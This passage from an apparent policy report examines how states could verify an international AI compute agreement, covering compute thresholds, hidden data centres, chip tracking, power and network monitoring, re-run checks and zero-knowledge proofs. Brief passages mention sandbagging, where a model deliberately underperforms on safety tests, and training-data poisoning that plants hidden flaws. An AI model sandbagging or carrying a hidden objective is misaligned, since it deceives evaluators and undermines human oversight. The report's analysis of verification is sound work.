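Post-training is harder to control. This is further training after the main run, which might, for example, make a model better at programming, and it can take very little compute. A's 10,000 chips would reach the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10²³ operations in less than three hours. The reference agreement counts post-training toward a model's total compute, but this does not help much if the model's weights are public, because anyone can then modify a copy. Harack and colleagues think it would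 be nearly impossible to govern all such changes.

They suggest keeping the weights of sensitive models in a few secure places, or designing models that resist further training. But evaluators sometimes use further training to bring out a model's hidden abilities, so a model that resisted it would also be harder to test.

A developer can also gain a great deal by using a finished model heavily, without training anything. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and needs two operations per weight to produce each word fragment. Even at a tenth of their training speed, A's 10,000 chips could produce 5 million fragments a second, enough to run 100,000 copies that each write 50 fragments a second. If the model is good at AI research, those copies might find the next improvement in training methods, and none of their work would count towards the threshold.

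Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an old one for dangerous research. In August 2025 they did not consider the second check urgent, because models then did not seem able to speed up AI research much. That view is now out of date. According to Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

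Finally, some dangerous models may be small. A model that designs proteins might need far less compute than a general-purpose chatbot. States could ban training data about weapons, but Harack and colleagues warn that a model might work out dangerous methods from ordinary published science. States can word a compute limit carefully enough to cover split training runs, but not small models or the use of finished ones.

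### Other rules that states could choose

Vaynman and Volpe suggested regulating what states do with AI instead of what they build. Harack and colleagues give four reasons why rules on use are generally harder to verify:

- People use models in many places and for many purposes. The same request to find a flaw in a computer system may come from a security company or a criminal.
- Monitors would see much more private and secret information.
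- A small amount of use might be enough to help design a weapon, so monitors would have to examine a large share of all use.
- Most ways of proving what a model did are many times slower than running the model.

An agreement could also require safety tests, which could cover small models and post-training that a compute threshold misses. These tests are good at revealing dangers that testers know how to look for. But *Position* (2026), a paper on AI testing, argues that tests of behaviour cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives or that its dangerous abilities stay within a certain limit. A model that fails to help with a weapon may lack the knowledge, but the testers may also have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have performed worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet mature enough to resolve these uncertainties.

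Rivals would also disagree about whether to keep the tests secret, as they would with software for monitoring biology. Tests would therefore work better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one. The threshold could identify the largest models, which could then be tested for particular dangers.

A cruder rule would limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one. Slow cables would let a data centre serve its customers but would make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, so the rule would expose few secrets. But it would obstruct permitted training, and it might fail if researchers found training methods that needed less communication between chips.

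The least demanding option is advance notice. Each state would tell the other about its largest training runs without letting anyone check. This would be a confidence-building measure, like the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues would start with such measures and build up to their full treaty.

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside verification. If an agreement only required states to declare their training runs, a state could report most of them accurately and omit the one its rival would most want to know about.

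## Could a state hide a large data centre or a stock of chips?

The hardest claim to test in the reference agreement is that state A has declared all its large clusters of chips. Suppose A installs 10,000 chips at an undeclared site and starts a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The run takes about 116 days, so state B has to find the site during construction or within four months of its opening, before A has the trained model.

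Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common type of AI chip. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split the enforcement of a compute limit into three jobs: stopping the misuse of chips that are already monitored, bringing new chips under monitoring as factories make them, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

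### How small could a hidden site be?

Nobody could hide the largest AI data centres. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, puts the 2026 capacity of Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, at the equivalent of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips. The leading sites of mid-2024 had the equivalent of 100,000. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, lists Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts (MW).

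At the speeds assumed for the reference agreement, Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 20 hours. A's hidden cluster would have less than a hundredth of Colossus 2's capacity and draw about 10 MW.

If B mainly fears falling behind, such a small site hardly matters. The reference agreement allows declared runs of any size, so A would have to hide hundreds of thousands of chips to gain a lead. But 10,000 chips may be enough to produce one dangerous ability, and the number needed will fall as training methods improve. A small hidden site would also matter much more under a treaty that limited everyone else to small runs.

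A state could also split a training run between sites, so Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitors may have to watch data centres with only about 5,000 chips.

### Ten ways to look

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods and sort them by whose consent they need.

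| Method | What B could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **No consent from A** | | |
| Satellite and other remote images | Where large, hot buildings are | Small sites look ordinary |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | Insiders may be few, loyal or afraid |
| Energy monitoring | Where there is a heavy, steady load | Other industries have one too |
| Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips | Misses home-made and older chips |
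| Financial intelligence | Large payments for chips | The real buyer may be hard to identify |
| **A's consent** | | |
| Data-centre inspections | How many chips a site holds | Covers only the sites inspectors visit |
| Chip-factory inspections | How many chips A makes | Misses unknown factories |
| Inspections of AI developers | What staff and records reveal | The work may be going on elsewhere |
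| **Agreed rules for chip makers** | | |
| Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Older chips lack it, and owners may tamper |
| Chip-based reporting | When a chip does forbidden work | The same |

Some ways of finding a hidden data centre or stock of chips depend partly on State A's cooperation. State B can photograph A's territory without asking, but to get electricity records it needs either A's power companies or its own spies. Whistleblowers can also speak more safely if A has agreed to let inspectors interview staff in private.

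### What satellites show

Analysts recognise an AI data centre more by its equipment than by the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three signs that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse: rows of cooling units with fans, backup generators lined up beside the building, and an electrical substation. Infrared images also show waste heat, which Wasil and colleagues think is hard to mask.

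These signs become harder to detect as a site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but usually need the sort of cooling towers found on much larger buildings. Such a site would stand out in the United States, where 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would have the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container.

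The results of one test are consistent with this. A program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres from above identified every site in its sample with more than 10 MW of power, but missed all four smaller ones. However, the sample was small, and nobody was trying to hide the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if A seriously tried to hide a site, B could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide.

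Recognising a data centre is also easier than finding one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that images are poorly suited to finding sites from scratch. Epoch AI found several Amazon data centres in Mississippi by searching images of one county, but only after The New York Times had reported that they existed. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 per cent. Most of the rest is not secret, as Epoch AI concentrates on large American sites. It also relies heavily on press reports and building permits, which a covert programme would not supply, though an intelligence agency would have better cameras and more staff than Epoch AI.

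Analysts can misread images even when they know where to look. Epoch AI once mistook one kind of cooling unit for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. Buildings of Amazon's standard design have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so its estimate for a site that uses 100 MW would usually fall between about 70 and 140 MW. That margin of error is larger than the power used by A's whole hidden cluster, so satellites would not reveal 10,000 extra chips inside a declared data centre, and inspectors would have to count the chips there.

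### Construction and electricity

Building work is easier to see than a finished site, because it changes a large area over many months. A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that a large one in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be running by the third quarter of 2025. Satellite images from that November showed that workers were still putting on the roof. Images taken during construction can also show the foundations, which indicate how many rows of equipment a hall will hold. But this sign is absent if the owner uses an existing building.

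The power supply is another sign of a large data centre. Scher and colleagues say that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses power on the scale of a small city, and think it unlikely that any large data centre today gets its power through buried transmission lines. At xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, an analyst compared a new substation with a similar one of known capacity and estimated that the new one could supply about 150 MW. The local utility's figures matched this estimate.

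An AI cluster also draws power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use less at night. A steady load of 10 MW narrows the search considerably, since a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above that size at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. But refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and some factories have steady loads too. A cluster of 100 chips is harder to find, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity.

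Better chips will make data centres even harder to detect from their electricity use, because they need less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site had 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW in September 2026, and projects 904,000 and 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, the power needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall from about 12 MW to just over 4 MW.

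### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Monitors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible today.

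The chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Many of the rest probably belong to small known companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million are unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

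Better records would reduce that number but might not reduce it enough. A's 10,000 chips are about 0.05 per cent of the world total. An audit that accounted for 99.9 per cent of all chips would still miss 20,000, enough for two such clusters. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem in large plants.

Scher and colleagues expect even classified government programmes to have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This helps B if it can get the seller's records. If A makes its own chips, B has to inspect A's factories, which requires A's consent.

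### What smuggling shows

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have repeatedly got round the rules. In the usual method, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Consignments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000.

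The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, according to Transformer. At roughly $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025, that would be about 32,000 chips, enough for three of A's hidden clusters. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars.

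In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. By October 2026 the company called the diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Even if that is true, a quantity too small to affect the race between the United States and China could still breach an agreement. The known cases mostly involve companies trying to evade American export controls. They show that thousands of chips can disappear from official records, but not that any government has a secret training site.

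### Asking a chip where it is

A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server at a known place sends it a signal, and the chip sends back a reply that confirms its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

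Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is but never closer. A chip's quick reply to a server in Malaysia can therefore show that the chip is not in Beijing, but a slow reply proves little. A disconnected chip does not reply at all, so B knows it is missing but not where it went. Scher and Thiergart add that the check depends on protecting each chip's secret key, since anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

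American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require a way to locate exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, or signals that show where the chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

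The semiconductor industry's association objected that the requirements were untested and might be unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could of course meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. In mid-November the Senate was still considering whether to add the measure to its annual defence bill.

On 30 November, without waiting for the law, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips they have and where, and would visit customers after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million.

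Location checks do not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in another country without moving any hardware, and A could do the same to avoid having a suspicious site at home. A House bill to restrict such rentals stalled in the Senate, but the Commerce Department took steps against such rentals in November 2026. Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

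These measures are also one-sided, because they would help Washington learn where its exports went without giving Beijing any information about American data centres. Chinese regulators have already questioned whether Nvidia's location features could give the United States access to their systems, which the company denies.

### Spies and whistleblowers

Somebody has to build, supply and run a hidden site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could be ready sooner than new monitoring devices, because they need no new technology. It is unclear how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are.

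Money can encourage people to talk. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and in one case three people shared $83 million. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reports that the Senate unanimously passed a bill in May 2026 to create a similar programme for chip smuggling. But people who expose their own state's secret programme risk prison for treason, unlike a bank employee in New York. The Soviet biological programme had tens of thousands of staff and had been expanding for well over a decade when Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

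A secret AI project could be much smaller. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring and chip rentals, and interview researchers and people close to them. It predicts that AI research will be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and data centres, and its other inputs have little physical presence.

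### Six weak signals

No single method would reliably find A's 10,000 chips, but B can use several. Suppose it has six sources of evidence: satellite images, electricity use, construction work, chip records, intelligence and whistleblowers, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing the site in time. The chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, so B has about an 88 per cent chance of finding the site.

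Real sources are less independent than this, because they can fail for the same reason. Satellite images, electricity use and construction work reveal a site only if it looks different from ordinary industry, and good security could stop both spies and whistleblowers. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that some common cause makes all six sources fail. If each source still succeeds 30 per cent of the time overall, it must succeed 40 per cent of the time when that cause is absent. B's chance of finding the site is then 0.75 × (1 − 0.6⁶), or about 72 per cent. Adding more sources of the same kind could never raise it above 75 per cent, but adding one that works differently, such as inspections at chip factories, could.

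More sources also mean more false alarms, which would also be a problem for software that flags suspicious laboratories. If each source wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites, again independently, about 265 of every 1,000 innocent buildings will set off at least one alarm. If B waits for two alarms, that number falls to about 33, but B's chance of finding A's site also falls, from 88 to 58 per cent in the independent case.

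## Can a computation be checked without revealing its secrets?

If B found A's chips, it would know where A could train a large model, but not what the chips were doing. Suppose A has declared a site with 15,000 chips, each of which performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A tells B that 10,000 of them will spend 116 days on a training run of 10²⁶ operations, while the other 5,000 answer customers' questions. B wants to confirm the size of the declared run and make sure the rest of the site is not training a second model. A wants to keep its model weights, code and training data secret.

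Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A keeps a register of what its chips did, B checks it, and the two sides then work out whether the unexplained time is enough for a violation. Over 116 days, A's 15,000 chips provide about 42 million chip-hours. The declared run uses 28 million, and A attributes the other 14 million to customers. If B can confirm 13 million of those, the remaining million could supply 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 4 per cent of the agreement's threshold. B would also have to add up the unexplained hours at A's other sites.

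B therefore needs a way to check the register. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, and think any one of them could verify compliance if states built it fully. Security features in the chips, taps on network cables, and physical sensors such as power meters would record what the machines did. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence would draw on what people know.

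### A signature from the chip

Some AI chips can already produce an attestation, a signed record of the software they ran. Nvidia offers this as part of confidential computing, a mode that keeps a customer's data secret even from the owner of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on a recent generation of chips. In outline:

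1. When the system starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file.
2. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that can be traced to the manufacturer.
3. B checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.
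4. The chip releases the keys for its encrypted session only if the checks succeed.

Proof that approved software started on a genuine chip does not show which model the run produced. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes linking signed records into a transcript of the whole run. The verifier confirms that the transcript contains both the training algorithm that A declared in advance and a fingerprint of the finished model. A could not then present the transcript of a small run alongside a model from a larger one.

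Chip-based checks could give B the most detailed view of what A's chips did while showing B only hashes and signatures. But B has to trust the manufacturer and everyone else who helped design and build the chip. A has to trust them too, because a chip that reports to B might have a hidden way of sending out more information.

Confidential computing is on sale, but its makers designed it to protect customers, not to settle disputes between states. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that in this mode Nvidia's H100 does not protect the chip's own memory or the links between chips. The next generation encrypts both, but millions of older chips are still in use. The UN brief on verification warns that confidential computing is probably not secure against every state. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about whether better hardware could be. The most optimistic thought such hardware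 could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought this was impossible.

States could instead attach a separate secure processor to each existing chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. That time has passed, and MIRI's 2026 summary of their work still describes it as a proposed design.

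### Fingerprints of the network traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. They cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance that a highly capable adversary has not tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. In their plan, each side relies on its own equipment and watches the other's:

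1. Everything that enters or leaves the data centre passes through a device on the network cables. The device overwrites the parts of each message where someone could easily hide information, and releases messages on a fixed schedule.
2. The device hashes the contents and sends B the hashes.
3. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives A a copy of everything that goes to B. A can see that B receives hashes and nothing else.
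4. A stores the original data. Later, B picks some of the hashes, and A has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to B.

The device needs random numbers for its overwriting. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

The device monitors what leaves the data centre, not the chips inside it. A could still do forbidden work there, but would have trouble getting the results out. Some information could escape hidden in the model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining gap. The best remedy would be to make the model's answers exactly repeatable,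 so that no information could be hidden in them.

Taps on the cables between chips would catch more because they would record the training itself, but they would also give B's equipment much closer access to A's methods.

In 2026 this device had been designed but not built. Cankaya and colleagues had run a software simulation at 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Faster devices already do similar jobs on ordinary networks. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A full system would also need inspectors, because the plan works only if the building has no other way to communicate with the outside world.

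### The rhythm of the power supply

During training, chips usually alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Answering customers' questions has no such regular cycle. B could therefore look for training by putting its own meter on the power supply, without trusting A's hardware or reading any of A's data.

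In 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that such measurements could identify training that a state was trying to hide, but thought they might if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Kimpson tested a similar idea on an Nvidia H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). He clamped a sensor to the chip's power cable, recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, and trained software to flag any readings that looked different.

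The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Two earlier systems, which had learned from examples of training, recognised ordinary training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. Their detection rate fell below 50 per cent against some unfamiliar disguises.

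One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the observed rate held, monitors on the 5,000 chips that serve customers at A's site would raise about 570 false alarms an hour. B could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would involve thousands of chips at once. But Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adjusted its disguises to beat the detector.

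The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If that recording is incomplete or corrupt, the monitor may miss training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can expose some, but not all, of these failures by running known training and checking whether the monitor detects it.

B could use far fewer sensors by measuring the power supply to a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this with a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Five minutes of data were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Testing every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day at that rate, so B would do better to judge a day's readings together.

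They then tried eight ways to hide the training, and only one worked. In its strongest form it hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, hiding the training also meant using 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. If the same increase applied to a run that normally takes 116 days, the run would take between 223 and 425 days.

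These figures come from simulated power data. The meter detects a regular power cycle, so other machinery with a similar cycle would also trigger it. At A's site, it would have to detect a second training run alongside the declared one. B would probably need separate meters for the chips that train models and the chips that serve customers.

### Re-running a random sample

A power meter can suggest that a run took place, but it can't confirm that the run followed A's description. B can check this by having part of the work repeated. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, called checkpoints. A would give B hashes of its checkpoints, code and data before B chose which parts to check, so that A could not alter its records after learning B's choice. Computers in a facility that both sides trusted would load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and compare the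 result with the checkpoint A had saved.

The number of checks B needs depends on how much cheating it wants to detect. If a fraction p of A's records is false and B checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,000 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The total number of records hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than 3,000.

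B may not need that many. Suppose A disguised a second run of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold, as work for customers. The run would use 2.8 million of the site's 42 million chip-hours, or about 6.7 per cent. If every record covers the same amount of computing, 44 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding part of it. For the same chance of finding a run of 10²³ operations, the limit on further training in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, B would need about 4,500 checks.

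How long each check takes depends on how finely A divides the declared run. If A split it into 10,000 segments, 3,000 checks would repeat 30 per cent of the run, which would take a facility with 1,000 chips almost a year. If A split it into a million segments, the same number of checks would take three and a half days, but A would have to save a million checkpoints. For a 200-gigabyte model, those would take up 200 million gigabytes of storage.

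A truthful record can also fail a check. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same computation can give slightly different results on different hardware, or on the same hardware if the work runs in a different order. Computers round as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds up to 1.01.

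If one honest record in 10,000 failed for such a reason, 3,000 checks would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. B could accept small differences, but that would give A some room to cheat. *SciCheck* (2026) takes a looser approach and tests whether a record looks like something a genuine run would produce. This allows for honest variation, but the verifier must set a threshold, and any threshold risks rejecting some honest runs or accepting some false ones.

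Software can also remove the differences. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights using software that does every calculation in a fixed order, which makes training somewhat slower. Anyone can repeat any step on ordinary hardware and get the same result, down to the last bit. The researchers argue that an exact match matters because a few examples slipped into the training data can give a model a hidden flaw, which looser checks could miss.

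The developers of OPEN-1B also published all the data, code and saved checkpoints. A would never do that, so it would have to send its secrets to the shared facility. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order", because A must be sure that nothing leaks out and B must be sure that the results are genuine. The UN brief suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together.

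If this worked, B would learn very little. Each pass or fail is a single bit, so 3,000 verdicts would fill less than 400 bytes. But if the facility leaked, B could obtain the whole model and the method for training it. In mid-2026 Amodo was building a small pilot that combined network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200s.

### Proof by mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a shared facility. A would turn the computation into a huge set of equations and commit to the secret numbers in them, much as it would with a hash. B would then challenge A to show that the equations held at randomly chosen points. A would almost certainly fail if its claim were false, and its answers would reveal nothing about the secret numbers beyond the claim itself. B would have to trust only the mathematics and the software that checked the proof.

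Proofs of this kind are far too slow for a large training run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on a small image-recognition network. At that rate, a run of a million steps would take more than 28 years, and A's model would be vastly larger. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduced the time to between 17 and 31 seconds per step, but only for a limited form of further training that changes a small part of a model. Checking each proof took less than a hundredth of a second on a laptop.

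Liang and colleagues set out to prove how well a finished model performs, instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses test material, and the developer proves the model's score on it. The main parts of the calculation took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

This could help with an agreement that required safety tests, because A could not substitute a different model after seeing the questions. It would not help with the reference agreement, because a test score does not show how much compute went into the model.

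### Inspectors on site

Human inspectors could start work much sooner. According to MIRI's summary, they could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately, using existing technology. They could also confirm that every cable passed through a tap and that nobody had interfered with the sensors. Scher and colleagues would add staff interviews, mainly to spot-check what a government had reported about its own companies.

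The main obstacle is institutional. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considered whether data centres could file detailed lists of their hardware, as nuclear plants do for their material. She rated its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand the lists.

Inspectors who walked through A's site would also learn more than they needed to, including how A connects and cools its chips, how much spare capacity it has, and perhaps which parts of the government use the site. They would still not know what the chips were computing.

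Scher and Thiergart say that most of the technical methods need years of development, but that more physical access can often replace them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the chip-based and external checks until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement that began soon would therefore depend most on the checks that expose the most sensitive information.

Like the methods for finding hidden sites, several of the six layers could fail together. Network taps and power sensors probably both need a trusted facility to analyse their results, and inspectors have to protect all the equipment.

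### When better checks expose more

Mark Daley (2026), writing in War on the Rocks, examines a very similar agreement between the United States and China and argues that an improvement in one part of verification can make another part worse. He issues three warnings:

- **Access exposes secrets.** Checks that give B more assurance can also show it A's weaknesses, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. If A limits what B sees, B is left with more doubt.
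- **Better analysis works both ways.** AI that can find a forbidden run in B's data can also find out other things about A. A series of harmless-looking attestations might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and breaks in the record might show how reliable its chips are. B could combine these with satellite images and job advertisements. It could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better software.
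- **Doubt creates demands for more access.** Opponents of the agreement at home can point to whatever uncertainty remains and insist on stricter checks, which would expose more.

The power experiments show how this could happen. A meter on the whole building would miss up to 13 per cent of the best-hidden runs over a day, and a politician opposed to the agreement would cite that figure. B might then ask for a sensor on every chip. The sensors would probably catch more runs, but they would also give B a second-by-second record of when A's experiments start, stop and fail.

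Daley therefore wants any monitoring system to have a property he calls filterability. The proof of compliance should be separable from everything else by technical means, not just by a promise that inspectors will ignore what they see. The inspected state should also be able to verify what the other side collected, kept and passed on. New START's neutron detector came close to filterability, since it showed whether an object was nuclear and very little else.

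The checks on A's site meet this standard to very different degrees.

| Check | What B needs to receive | What else B might learn | Can A verify what B received? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | Signed hashes | How often A starts runs or changes its software | Only if A trusts the chip |
| Network taps | Hashes of traffic | How busy the site is | Yes, A gets a copy |
| Power sensors | An alarm, or the readings behind it | When runs start, stop and fail | Only if the sensor's output also passes through A |
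| Re-running | A pass or a fail | Everything, if the facility leaks | Yes, if A also controls the exits |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Inspectors | Their report | Layout, spare capacity, perhaps customers | No, A cannot check what they remember |

Zero-knowledge proofs come closest to Daley's standard, but they cannot yet cover a large training run. Network taps combined with re-running come next, at least in theory. Hashes also reduce the danger that B will learn more from old data later, because even much better software should not be able to recover the contents from them. Stored power readings lack this protection, so A would want B to delete them after an agreed time, but would find it hard to confirm that B had done so.

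But A can sometimes give B greater assurance without revealing more secrets. If A's computations were exactly repeatable, B would have fewer false alarms and A would have fewer places to hide information, yet B would still receive only a pass or a fail. Faster proofs would have a similar effect. Daley's warnings apply most strongly to inspectors and sensors, which collect information about everything around them, and less to checks limited to one question agreed in advance.

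Daley considers it conjecture that any system could keep the proof separate from the secrets while a determined state was trying to break it. By mid-2026, researchers had begun to test the equipment. Amodo describes a trial by Lucid Computing, a start-up that has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of specialists tries to defeat it. The team, not the company, controls the test plan, and it publishes failures as well as successes.

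## Would Washington and Beijing accept being checked?

Engineers can test monitoring equipment in a research cluster, but a rival state would need the host government's permission to install it in a working data centre. The monitoring that the United States and China would accept depends partly on which of them is ahead in AI, or thinks it is.

### Leaders, followers and near-equals

Suppose state A has a long lead over state B in AI. By monitoring B, A would learn how quickly its rival is catching up. But A has more to lose if the monitoring leaks secrets, because its laboratories contain the methods that B most wants to copy. B could learn a great deal inside those laboratories, but it might not want A to see how far behind it is. British ministers had the same worry about their stocks of war material in 1932.

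The two would also prefer different limits. A would dislike a ceiling on the size of training runs, because it would stop A first and give B time to catch up. B would dislike a rule that slowed both at the same rate, because it would preserve A's lead.

Two states that are nearly level have about the same amount to hide, which makes a fair exchange of inspections easier to design. Neither can count on winning, so both should value a slower race. But a small secret advance could put one of them ahead, so they would need to watch each other more closely than unequal rivals would.

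The United States and China fall between these cases. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. Both could be right, because the country in the lead risks little by talking, while a country that expects to catch up has little reason to accept a limit that would stop it.

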